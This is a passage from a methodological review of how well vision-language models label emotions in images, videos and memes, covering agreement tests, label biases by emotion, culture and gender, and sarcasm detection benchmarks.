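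Omar and colleagues checked the test on a dataset of object photographs with known answers, using 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer, but evoked emotion rarely has one.

Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items are often enough to test whether a model can replace a rater. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111, and all but one model averaged between 70 and 150. These figures exclude every model that failed with 300 items, so a failure with 100 may only mean that the sample was too small. Even when 100 items are enough for the overall decision, they are too few to judge how the model handles a rare emotion.

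### EmoVid: a check on 1% of the clips

Many projects compare agreement scores without a formal test. One is *EmoVid*, a dataset of emotional video clips in which most of the labels depend on this comparison. Three people labelled about 20% of the film and animation clips with Mikels' eight emotions. A small VLM, NVILA-Lite-2B, was then fine-tuned (further trained) on these labels and labelled the remaining 80%.

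To check the result, three people independently labelled a random 1% of the model's clips (about 130). Cohen's kappa averaged 0.311 between pairs of people and 0.301 between a person and the model. The creators concluded that the model's labels were similar in quality to human ones.

The comparison is fair in one important way, because both figures compare individuals on the same clips. However, the difference of 0.01 is imprecise, since with 130 clips a single kappa near 0.3 is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.3704 for all four sets of labels. This is surprisingly high, because Fleiss' kappa should be close to the average of the pairwise kappas on the same data.

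The published figures are enough for a rough version of AltRA-Test, with kappa in place of alpha. A mixed panel would have an average kappa of (0.311 + 2 × 0.301) / 3 = 0.304, a loss of 0.007. That is well within the margin of 0.1 × (1 − 0.311) = 0.069, but with so few clips, sampling error could still change the result. Even a clear pass would mean only that the model was about as good as one of these raters, who agreed rather weakly.

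The same VLM later judged whether AI-generated videos expressed the right emotion. One of the video generators had been trained on EmoVid, which includes labels from that VLM. The generator's score for text prompts rose from 44% to 48% after this training, but some of the gain could come from learning the VLM's mistakes. A separate study with 15 people is better evidence. They ranked the trained generator first for emotional expression in 66% of comparisons with its original version and another generator.

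### EmoTrace-Bench: single videos and group averages

Wang and colleagues used an automated judge to compare 12 video generators by how often their videos expressed a requested emotion. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all 5,376 videos, and people labelled 1,120 of them. The researchers used 896 of the labelled videos, from two generators, to refine the judge's instructions and kept the other 224, from a third generator, for testing.

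On single videos, the judge agreed with the human consensus about as often as people agreed with one another. But the task was easier than ordinary labelling because the judge and the people knew which emotion to look for and only had to say whether it was present, so the results are weak evidence about a model that has to choose among eight emotions. The test videos also had only two initial raters, too few for AltRA-Test and fewer than recommended for the alt-test.

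Comparing generators depends more on average scores than on scores for single videos. The judge's average scores were within 4 percentage points of the human ones for the two generators used in tuning, but 4 to 6 points too low for the third. Per-video agreement alone would not reveal this bias. For example, a judge that disagrees with people on 15% of videos will have an average 5 points too low if it misses the emotion in 10% of videos and wrongly reports it in 5%.

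Wang and colleagues also calculated the success rate for each combination of generator and emotion. The judge and the people ranked these combinations very similarly (rank correlation 0.94). This supports using the judge to find large differences, but it does not show that the rates are right, because a judge that scored every combination 5 points too low would produce the same ranking.

Small differences between generators are less certain. The judge rated the top two as successful in 87.0% and 84.8% of videos, and Wang and colleagues sensibly put them in the same group. The human check covered only three of the 12 generators, so we don't know how much the judge's error varies across the other nine. A second judge, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, agreed reasonably well with Gemini on the 224 test videos (kappa 0.62 to 0.68), but two models can make the same mistakes.

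### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree, because replacing one noisy label with another changes almost nothing. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that gave random labels. It never passed AltRA-Test when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The alt-test has a related weakness. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, unreliable raters became easier to beat as the number of categories grew, because more items ended in ties. This is a particular concern for long lists of emotions.

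Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under the alt-test always returns the raters' majority label, right or wrong. If most raters miss the sarcasm in a meme and label it as happiness, a model that makes the same mistake scores higher on that meme than one that correctly detects the sarcasm. A model that copied the readers in the study by Bagdon and colleagues would also pass, although those readers often misjudged what the writers meant.

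Passing either test also does not show that the model estimates the share of each emotion correctly, because both tests, like kappa, largely ignore the direction of the model's errors. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that for 8 of the 100 memes the model's label differs from the one all three raters chose. The alt-test result would be the same whether those errors were spread evenly over the emotions or were all angry memes labelled as happiness, but in the second case the errors by themselves would lower the estimated share of anger by 8 percentage points.

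*EmoVid* moves from one claim to the other. Anger is the most common label for its film clips, at 22%, and the paper says this imbalance reflects the real emotional landscape of film. The model supplied about four-fifths of those labels, and the published check compares only kappas. Reporting how often the three people and the model each labelled the same 130 clips "anger" would have tested the claim more directly. With so few clips, though, the human share would be uncertain by up to about 7 percentage points.

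## Errors by emotion, intensity, culture and person shown

Scores averaged over a collection can hide errors that mostly affect one emotion or one group of people. Nowicki and colleagues report errors by emotion in unusual detail. They tested 16 VLMs on three image libraries that psychologists use to evoke emotions: IAPS (692 photographs), NAPS (504 photographs) and LAI-GAI (480 AI-generated images). Between 39 and 70 people had rated each image on a scale for every emotion, and the reference label was the emotion with the highest average rating.

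### Accuracy by emotion

Gemini 3 Flash did best on both photograph libraries, with a weighted F1 of 68.5% on IAPS and 84.2% on NAPS. Weighted F1 weights each emotion's score by its number of images, and happiness was the top-rated emotion for more than half of the photographs in each library. If all six emotions counted equally, the model would score only 46% on IAPS and 57% on NAPS.

Anger and surprise explain much of the difference. Averaged over the 16 models, F1 for each of these two emotions was 11% to 12% in both libraries, compared with 78% and 85% for happiness. The figures for anger are very uncertain, because people rated anger highest for only 22 images in IAPS and 7 in NAPS. One more correct label among those 7 would raise a model's recall by 14 percentage points. Surprise was the top-rated emotion for 61 IAPS images, so its low score there is harder to attribute to a small sample.

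The counts for Gemini 3 Flash on IAPS show how these errors change the estimated shares:

| Emotion | Top-rated by people | Chosen by the model | Ratio | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 22 | 5 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Disgust | 67 | 97 | 1.45 | 47 |
| Fear | 67 | 127 | 1.90 | 60 |
| Happiness | 372 | 349 | 0.94 | 315 |
| Sadness | 103 | 101 | 0.98 | 62 |
| Surprise | 61 | 13 | 0.21 | 4 |

The model's counts are calculated from its published precision and recall, except the anger count, which is what remains of the total. The model labels fear nearly twice as often as people do, and surprise about a fifth as often. Its sadness count nearly matches the human count, but 39 of its 101 sadness labels are wrong.

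Most of the newer commercial models did worse than older ones on the AI-generated images, which had 12 possible labels. The newer models are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.0%, compared with 74.8% for Gemma 3 27B, an open model without reasoning. It also scored 10.3 points lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the images that both processed.

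Joy accounts for about 9 of those 10.3 points. People rated joy highest for 150 images, but Gemini 3 Flash chose it for only 26. It chose "nurturant love" (the feeling one has towards a child) for 66 images and awe for 56, while people rated these highest for 14 and 30 images respectively. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may lead to second-guessing on simple images, but they did not test this. Or the model may have chosen the most specific pleasant emotion that fitted, while people rated joy highest. Reasoning alone is probably not the cause, since the open reasoning model Qwen3-VL-Thinking 30B scored 69.5% on the same images.

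### Intensity and arousal

Seven of the models also gave intensity ratings for each emotion. To judge these ratings, Nowicki and colleagues compared them with split-half agreement, the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the human raters. (For IAPS, they estimated it from published summary figures.)

| Scale | LAI-GAI: two halves of raters | LAI-GAI: Gemini 3 Flash | IAPS: two halves of raters | IAPS: Gemini 3 Flash |
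|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | .98 | .96 | .97 | .86 |
| Sadness | .98 | .96 | .97 | .87 |
| Valence | .98 | .97 | .97 | .87 |
| Anger | .97 | .88 | .96 | .84 |
| Surprise | not rated | not rated | .92 | .59 |
| Arousal | .69 | .39 | .85 | .58 |

On disgust, sadness and valence, the model reached about 98% of split-half agreement on the generated LAI-GAI images, but only about 90% on the IAPS photographs. On arousal, it reached 56% on the generated images and 68% on the photographs. The LAI-GAI figures for valence are for that dataset's scale of positive feelings.

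A model can exceed split-half agreement, which Nowicki and colleagues call a ceiling, because the average of half the raters is noisier than the average of all of them. If two halves correlate at r, the full group's average has a reliability of 2r / (1 + r), and a perfect prediction of the underlying average would correlate with the group's average at the square root of that reliability. For arousal on LAI-GAI, the reliability is 0.82 and the highest expected correlation is about 0.90. The model's correlation is 0.39, less than half of that, so noise in the human ratings is not the main reason it is low.

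The models also tended to overstate how strongly people would react. Their average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scales and 1.29 points on the nine-point scale. For fear on IAPS, their ratings correlated with people's at .82 on average but were off by 1.40 points. If a researcher counted every image rated above a fixed threshold as fearful, the share of fearful images would therefore probably be too high. Fitting a line from model ratings to human ratings on part of the validation sample should remove most of a consistent overestimate. This would help much less with arousal, where the models also rank the images poorly.

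### Why models miss some emotions

Nowicki and colleagues mainly attribute the errors to missing context. Anger often depends on judging that somebody has acted unfairly, and surprise depends on what a person expected, whereas the cause of disgust or fear is more often visible. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but the human raters saw the same still images, and two halves of them agreed at .96 on anger and .92 on surprise in IAPS. The images must have given people enough information to judge these emotions consistently, at least when combined with ordinary background knowledge. Newer models may also get more information from the same images. On NAPS, Gemini 3 Flash's surprise ratings correlated with people's at .82, compared with an average of .54 for all seven models.

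A model given more context may not use it. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) shuffled the frames of videos showing facial expressions. The F1 scores of two specialised video models fell by about 15%, but those of most VLMs barely changed, which suggests that these VLMs made little use of the order of events. Adding written descriptions of the facial movements between frames raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 only from 0.245 to 0.273 on one dataset.

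Agarwal and colleagues also argue that VLMs fail on emotions that are rare in their training data. They tested models on 11 emotions, with 45 videos of each. Because the training data are not public, they used the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books as a substitute. This frequency correlated with F1 at .79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and .80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 for happiness but only 0.09 for helplessness. The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never did the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues reason that if the two emotions were simply similar, the models would make mistakes in both directions.

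Neither result is conclusive. The correlation is based on 11 emotions, and the rarer words, such as "helplessness" and "disappointment", also name subtler expressions that would be harder to recognise anyway. If disappointment is a kind of sadness, that could also explain the one-way errors, because "sadness" fits a disappointed face better than "disappointment" fits a sad one.

Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. Training Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos, with equal numbers for each emotion, improved its results on the rare emotions. But rarity doesn't explain the errors on IAPS and LAI-GAI well, because "anger" and "surprise" are ordinary words, and Gemini 3 Flash far overused the unusual term "nurturant love".

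Some apparent errors may come from the categories or the human labels. Raters gave high surprise scores to an IAPS photograph of two nude men, probably in part because the list of emotions had no option such as sexual arousal. IAPS and NAPS also have no neutral category for images that evoke almost no emotion. Other datasets have noisy labels, including the portraits used by Hallmen and colleagues.

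The average ratings in IAPS are much more reliable, so noise matters there mainly when two emotions nearly tie. If people rate an image 4.1 for sadness and 4.0 for anger, a model that answers "anger" is marked wrong even though people rated the two emotions almost equally. Near ties could help explain why Gemini 3 Flash ranks images well by anger but never labels the angry ones correctly. Near ties alone would not nearly double the count for fear, unless the model consistently favoured fear in those cases. A researcher can test this by recalculating the results using only images whose top emotion leads by at least one point. Any remaining errors are unlikely to be due to near ties.

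### Labels that models favour

Removing options from the list of labels shows which ones a model defaults to when it is wrong. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,442 clips of actors expressing one of six emotions, including neutral. When Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n made mistakes, they most often answered "neutral". With that option removed, Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answers were mainly "happy", so a study that uses this model and leaves "neutral" off the list could overestimate happiness. After "neutral", Gemma 3n's default labels came in a different order.

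Models do not always overuse "neutral". On the AI-generated images, Gemini 3 Flash chose it for 25 images, while people rated it highest for 42. The two studies' results may differ because Kim and colleagues asked about expressed emotion and Nowicki and colleagues asked about evoked emotion.

Models also differ in whether they drift towards pleasant or unpleasant emotions. People rated happiness highest for 372 of the 692 IAPS images (54%). Judging by their precision and recall, Qwen2.5-VL 72B chose happiness for about 339 (49%) and Gemma 3 27B for only about 218 (32%). By contrast, *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* reports a bias towards positive emotions in tests of three Gemini models from early 2025. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models consistently favour positive emotions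 and others negative or neutral ones. Correcting every model in the same direction would therefore make some of them worse.

### Culture and language

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDAR, a benchmark built from scenes that may suggest different emotions in different cultures. A picture of white lanterns, for example, may suggest mourning to viewers in East Asia and a peaceful or festive scene to viewers elsewhere. CEDAR covers seven languages, each with 400 items that combine an image with text and 1,166 that use text alone. For each item, at least five native speakers of its language chose one of 14 emotions, usually by judging how a character would feel.

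Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the items with images, at 41%. It scored 50% in English but only 29% in Chinese and Japanese. A lack of training text probably doesn't fully explain this gap, because the model scored 43% in Swahili, which has far less text online than Chinese or Japanese.

These scores probably understate accuracy on everyday images. Dai and colleagues kept only scenes for which three AI models had predicted different emotions in different languages, and then favoured those with the largest differences. Two of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the 17 tested. Native speakers may agree with one another less in some languages than in others, which would lower a model's score in those languages even if it understood the cultures equally well.

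The models also chose some emotions too often and others too rarely. Dai and colleagues divided the number of times a model chose an emotion by the number of items with that reference label, as in the table for IAPS above. On the items with images, the models tended to overuse surprise and amusement and underuse contentment and embarrassment. On IAPS, however, Gemini 3 Flash chose surprise for only about a fifth as many images as people did. The studies used different models, lists of emotions and questions, so it isn't safe to apply a correction factor from one study to another.

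Dai and colleagues then grouped the 14 emotions by valence and arousal. Nearly all the models chose high-arousal emotions too often, but they differed in whether they favored pleasant or unpleasant ones. On the text-only items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose unpleasant, high-arousal emotions such as anger and fear 10.6 percentage points too often. GPT-4o chose pleasant, high-arousal emotions such as amusement 14.2 points too often. In Japanese, the models typically chose sadness or embarrassment about 20 points too rarely. In English, their errors on each group were close to zero, so an English validation sample would not have revealed the problem in Japanese.

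Writing the prompt in the local language does not solve this. Gemma 3 27B scored 30% on the Japanese items with images when prompted in Japanese, 39% when prompted in Arabic and 44% when prompted in English. Qwen3-VL 8B, the other model tested this way, also did best with English prompts. Describing the viewer may not help either. When Nowicki and colleagues told two models each rater's age, gender and country, the models' predictions generally got slightly worse. The largest losses they cite were for Gemma 3 27B, at 0.21 standard deviations for disgust and 0.27 for sadness. This is weak evidence because they tested only two models on one library, but it gives no reason to replace local raters with a description of them in the prompt.

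### Gender, race and age of the person shown

Models could learn stereotypes from the images they are trained on. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that, in a huge public collection of web images, men were over-represented among faces labelled angry or disgusted, and women among those labelled happy. The associations were weak overall, and those between emotion and race depended on which model had labelled the faces. Because the emotion labels were automatic, the audit cannot separate differences in how people pose online from labelling errors.

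Swapping a person's gender while keeping everything else the same is a more direct test. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, using 1,000 written descriptions of EMOTIC images. They asked six language models which of 26 emotions the person felt, and compared how often each emotion appeared for men and for women. Of the 155 comparisons they could make, 4 had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 8 expected by chance.

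That is reassuring, but their test was not very sensitive because it treated the male and female versions as unrelated samples. Suppose a model answers "anger" for 120 of 1,000 men and 100 of the same 1,000 people described as women. An ordinary chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.15. But suppose also that only 40 answers changed with gender, 30 of them giving anger only to the man and 10 only to the woman. McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs that changed, gives

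χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10,

and a p-value of about 0.002. Researchers who swap gender, race or age should use a paired test like this, and report how many labels changed in each direction. Changes that cancel out leave the totals equal but still affect individual labels.

Kamruzzaman, Cercas and colleagues (2025) note that other studies have found gender stereotypes. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the question asked. Herbert and colleagues asked about another person's emotions, while an earlier study they cite asked how the model itself would feel in a situation if it had a given gender. The descriptions Herbert and colleagues used also contained no faces, so their results provide little evidence about errors that depend on appearance.

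Studies of faces have found larger differences. *From Bias to Balance*, which tested GPT-4o, Gemini and two other models, found that anger was mislabelled as disgust 2.1 times as often for Black women as for white women. The effect on a count depends on how common the error is, since a rise from 20% to 42% would matter far more than a rise from 1% to 2.1%, which would hardly matter. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) compared several facial expression classifiers, including CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It found the largest gaps by race and the smallest by age. Both studies predate many of the models above, so their figures may not hold for newer VLMs.

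Differences between groups can also come from how people pose. *Reading Smiles* (2025) found that VLMs' performance changed consistently with whether teeth were visible. If the women in a collection show their teeth more often than the men, accuracy could differ by gender even if gender itself had no effect on the model. Human raters use similar cues, and in *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database* they correctly labelled 90% of happy faces with an open mouth and 80% of those with a closed mouth.

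Human accuracy can also vary with the race of the person shown. In *The Development of Emotion Recognition Skills from Childhood to Adolescence*, young participants recognised anger in 93% of white faces, 90% of African American faces, 84% of Latino faces and 68% of Asian faces. The Toronto study found no difference in accuracy by ethnicity, but it tested only happy and neutral faces. If raters are less reliable for one group, a model's agreement with them will probably be lower for that group. Researchers should therefore calculate human-human agreement separately for each group and compare it with model-human agreement for the same group.

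### How to check for these errors

A single table of model labels against human labels can hide differences between groups, so each important group needs its own table. Suppose that a validation sample contains 200 images of men and 200 of women, and that people label 40 in each group as angry:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Angry images that the model finds | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Other images that it labels as anger | 16 of 160 | 8 of 160 |
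| Correct on anger or not anger | 88% | 88% |
| Share of anger according to people | 20% | 20% |
| Share of anger according to the model | 24% | 16% |

The model makes 24 errors in each group, but most are false alarms for men and misses for women. Its labels would therefore show a gender difference that the raters' labels do not. The estimated gap in recall is 20 percentage points, but the sample is too small to measure it well (95% interval about 0 to 40). A researcher comparing groups should base the sample size on the smallest group and the rarest important emotion, not on the collection as a whole.

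The quickest way to find labels the model overuses is to list its label frequencies beside the human ones, as in the IAPS table. Researchers should do this separately for each language or group, and always alongside the full table. Choosing the main comparisons in advance also helps, because six emotions and four groups give 24 frequencies to check, and at least one will probably look unusual by chance at the 5% level. A second random sample is the best way to check whether an unexpected gap is real.

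## Errors on humour, sarcasm and memes

Memes need a separate check because many display one feeling and convey another. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheerful cartoon dog with the caption "another great Monday". The person posting it is complaining about work, but VLMs often just describe the dog and summarise the caption.

### How a joke gets the wrong label

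A model can label the dog meme as happiness because it takes the word "great" literally or because it treats the dog's smile as the meme's message. Both mistakes produce the same label, so counting labels cannot show which one the model made.

In other memes, the joke depends on a conflict between picture and text. *Focus on What You Need* (Wu, 2026) describes a post that pairs a temperature of 103°F with a remark about enjoying the cooler weather. Only the combination shows that the post is a complaint. Wu's specialised sarcasm detector missed the sarcasm, apparently because it did not connect 103°F with extreme heat.

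Readers also need cultural knowledge to understand some jokes. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions "Netflix and chill", an American euphemism for sex that an outsider could read as an invitation to watch a film.

A model's label can mix up the feeling towards a joke's target with the viewer's amusement. A meme that mocks a politician may express contempt and still make people laugh. Happiness is then a reasonable label for the evoked emotion but a wrong one for the intended emotion. Human raters can mix up the two as well. For the Memotion dataset, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 8* (Sharma, Bhageria and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers labelled 9,871 memes for overall sentiment, humour, sarcasm and offensiveness. In the published table, 62% of the "very offensive" memes had a positive or very positive sentiment label, compared with 54% of the inoffensive ones. Some workers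 were probably reporting that they enjoyed the joke.

A literal reading can make memes look happier or sadder than they are. Zhao and colleagues sort posts by surface feeling and real feeling, which separates sincere posts from sarcasm (positive on the surface, negative underneath) and "dark joy" (the reverse), such as a weeping face captioned "My team finally won". The overall bias of a model that reads posts literally therefore depends on whether sarcasm or dark joy is more common in the collection. Captions alone are a poor guide to this. For *MER-Bench*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 3,117 memes whose overall feeling was negative, and some of them had neutral or even positive captions.

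### Jokes without an amusement category

Ekman's six emotions do not include amusement. A viewer who must choose among them may label a funny meme as surprise instead of happiness, because a punchline is usually unexpected. A model can choose happiness for a joke that people label as surprise, or the reverse.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 memes amuse viewers, 100 make them happy in some other way and 50 surprise them:

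| | Happiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: amusing memes | 400 | 100 |
| Raters: all memes | 500 | 150 |
| Model: amusing memes | 475 | 25 |
| Model: all memes | 575 | 75 |

The model assigns half as much surprise as the raters do, although neither result comes from misreading a joke. The raters' 50% for happiness is also easy to misinterpret, because four-fifths of it is amusement and some of the jokes may be about debt or loneliness.

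For evoked emotion, the simplest solution is to add amusement to the list or use Mikels' eight categories. For intended emotion, it is better to ask separately whether the maker meant the meme to be funny and what feeling it expresses about its subject. A meme about a hated job can then count as both a joke and an expression of anger.

### How far people agree about memes

Five workers labelled each Memotion meme, and a majority vote decided the label. Under this method, 79% of the memes counted as sarcastic to some degree. Sharma and colleagues noted that the emotion people see in a meme depends on personal perception, but they reported no agreement coefficient.

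The results of the competition on this dataset are a reason for caution. The best system scored a macro-F1 of 0.35 for positive, neutral or negative sentiment, while random guessing in proportion to the labels would score about 0.33. For sarcasm, the best score was 0.52, and guessing would score about 0.50. The systems of 2020 were weak, but noisy labels would also have lowered the scores.

To build MemeBridge, Zhu and colleagues asked 100 Americans to contribute ten memes each and kept 621 after several rounds of filtering. Four other Americans labelled each meme as positive, neutral or negative, and also chose from the labels sarcastic, humorous, motivational and offensive. Average agreement was 66.2% for sentiment and 75–90% for the other labels.

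These figures make agreement look stronger than it was, because they give the proportion of the four raters who chose the most popular answer. If four people picked one of three sentiments at random, that proportion would average 59%. For a yes-or-no label, random answers would give 69%, or more if one answer were much more common than the other. The sentiment of these memes was therefore largely a matter of individual opinion.

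Culture also affects how people label memes. Sixty-three Chinese participants labelled the same memes, with two participants per meme, and matched the American sentiment label 45.0% of the time. They matched it less often on memes that required cultural knowledge (43.5%) than on the others (53.0%). Labelling every meme neutral would have matched at least about 46% of the time.

Americans were also poor at predicting how Chinese viewers would misunderstand a meme. In a multiple-choice test of the memes' meaning, Chinese participants chose a wrong answer written by GPT-4 in 24.0% of cases, but one based on an American's prediction in only 17.1%. A study of how Chinese users react to American memes therefore cannot rely on American raters.

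MemeBridge also shows how a lenient scoring rule can inflate a model's score. GPT-4o scored 84.3% on the four further labels (humorous, sarcastic, motivational and offensive), far above the Chinese participants' 48.9%. But Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included all the reference labels, even if it also included wrong ones. At most 62 of the 621 memes were motivational or offensive, so answering "humorous and sarcastic" every time would have scored at least 90%. Zhu and colleagues checked that nobody chose all four labels, but that check would not detect someone who always chose these two. On sentiment, where this problem does not arise, GPT-4o scored 54.2%, and the three smaller models scored between 35% and 40%, below the score for always answering "neutral".

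### Missing sarcasm

Many sarcastic posts pair a picture with a caption that does not fit it. A model could therefore do well on a sarcasm test by detecting any mismatch, without understanding the joke. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, separated the two. They took 1,000 sarcastic posts from MMSD2.0, a collection of Twitter posts, and gave each image three captions:

- the original sarcastic caption
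- a literal description of the image, written by an AI model
- a literal description of a different but similar-looking image

Only the first is sarcastic, although the third also conflicts with the picture. The researchers asked each model "Is the caption sarcastic with respect to the image?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of caption. The last column counts an image only if the model was right about both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

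| | Sarcastic | Mismatched | Literal | Sarcastic and mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 7.4 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4 | 96.7 | 39.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 | 99.3 | 84.8 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5 | 85.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.9 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6 | 86.3 | 83.2 | 73.9 |
| *People* | *71.5* | *100.0* | *93.5* | *71.5* |

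The first three models missed most of the sarcasm because they nearly always answered "no" to captions that conflicted with the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest model tested, did about as well as people on the last column but made different mistakes. It called 14% of the mismatched captions sarcastic. People never did that, but they missed more than a quarter of the sarcastic posts.

The human figures come from two annotators who judged 400 image-caption pairs. They agreed on 77.5% of their sarcasm judgments, with a kappa of 0.52. This is only moderate agreement, even on a simple yes-or-no question, so some of the models' apparent misses may be posts that few readers would find sarcastic.

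A model that answers "no" too often may still produce useful probabilities. Mukhametsharip and colleagues also compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Given a random pair of one sarcastic and one mismatched caption, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured "yes" more strongly for the sarcastic one 90% of the time. A researcher could use a human-labelled sample to find a better cut-off for such a model. The 90% may partly reflect writing style, though, because Twitter users wrote the sarcastic captions and AI models wrote the others. A simple classifier given only the captions told the two kinds apart with 99.6% accuracy.

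### Seeing sarcasm that is not there

Other models make the opposite mistake when a researcher asks them directly about sarcasm. Wu cites an older result for GPT-4V on MMSD, the predecessor of MMSD2.0. Given no examples, the model found 96.5% of the sarcastic posts, but only 59.4% of the posts it called sarcastic were labelled that way in the dataset. It must have called about 65% of all posts sarcastic, when only 40% had that label.

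Bad labels probably don't explain most of those false alarms. MMSD's labels came from hashtags, and people can be sarcastic without using one, so some of the posts GPT-4V flagged may have been sarcastic. But when other researchers checked the labels for MMSD2.0, the number of sarcastic posts in the test set rose by only 78, from 959 to 1,037, while GPT-4V had more than 600 false alarms.

Newer open models show the same pattern on memes. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, tested four VLMs on 538 memes and posts, 296 of them sarcastic. They report accuracy and F1, from which precision and recall follow:

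| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95% | 57% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 79% | 67% |

A model that always answered "sarcastic" would have 100% recall and 55% precision, so the first three models barely distinguished the two classes. GPT-5.5 produced the reference labels, which other models and then people checked, so they are not independent human judgments.

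Results on the two benchmarks differ partly because of their non-sarcastic items. In PragMatch, these are plain descriptions with no joke in them. Sharma and Patil used real memes and posts, many of them presumably humorous but sincere, which are easier to mistake for sarcasm. Someone labelling a meme collection should expect items more like Sharma and Patil's.

Neither sarcasm test included a closed model from 2026, so they do not show whether the strongest current systems still over-report. Sharma and Patil tested three closed models on a related task, judging whether 354 memes were harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 79%, GPT-5.5 on 69% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 68%. These scores suggest memes were still difficult for strong models in spring 2026, but a model can misjudge harm for reasons unrelated to sarcasm. Researchers using a newer closed model will have to measure both kinds of error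 themselves.

### Words that trigger the answer

Mukhametsharip and colleagues also tested whether models depend on superficial signs of sarcasm. They removed cues from sarcastic captions and added them to mismatched ones. The cues were words such as "ironic", social-media habits such as hashtags, and text that supposedly appeared in the image. Three people checked 150 of the captions with added cues, and for 94% of these captions, a majority judged that the correct answer had stayed the same.

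Adding some cues sharply lowered accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B judged 86% of the mismatched captions correctly at first, but only 24% after the researchers added sarcastic wording and 64% after they added supposed image text. Hashtags and similar habits lowered its accuracy only to 84%. LLaVA-v1.6-7B fell from 86% to 9% with supposed image text. Removing cues from sarcastic captions had a smaller effect, lowering Qwen3-VL-32B's average from 87% to 82%.

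A community's writing habits can affect emotion counts. If one group of users often writes "lol" or "how ironic" on sincere posts, a model may classify those posts as sarcastic and assign them the wrong emotion.

### From sarcasm to sentiment and intent

A model can recognise that a meme is sarcastic and still choose the wrong emotion, so tests of sarcasm detection are only indirect evidence about emotion labels. *On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification* (Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on several labels for the same Memotion memes, using different prompts. The average weighted F1 was 30% for sentiment, 27% for humour and 19% for sarcasm. The paper attributes the errors to models relying too much on surface features and missing visual irony. The scores are very low, but some of the errors are probably due to mistakes in Memotion's labels,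 and the models are now outdated.

Zhao and colleagues gave newer closed models the harder task of explaining what a person meant by posting a meme on Reddit. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording matched a reference answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored 44.9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40.3 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.4. All three did better when asked to explain how the meme related to the rest of the post, scoring 60.4, 57.1 and 48.5 respectively, which fits the idea that intent is harder than content. However, this measure gives a low score to a correct answer in different words, so 44.9 does not mean that the model understood fewer than half of the posts.

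### How to test a model on ironic memes

The validation sample should record which memes are ironic. After choosing an emotion, each rater can answer a second question: "Does the maker mean something different from what the picture and caption seem to say?" The options should be "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". Memes without a majority answer should form a separate group.

The researcher can then calculate errors separately for ironic and sincere memes. Suppose that a sample of 400 memes gives these results for anger:

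| | Ironic | Sincere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Angry according to people | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Angry memes that the model finds | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| Other memes that it labels as anger | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of anger according to people | 60% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Share of anger according to the model | 15% | 10% | 11.25% |

The model finds 90% of the sincere anger and 25% of the ironic anger, so the overall recall of 47% doesn't reflect its recall on either group. The share of sincere memes that it labels as angry is exactly right. A correction based on the combined figures would fail on a collection, or a group of users, with more irony. The recall of 25% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points.

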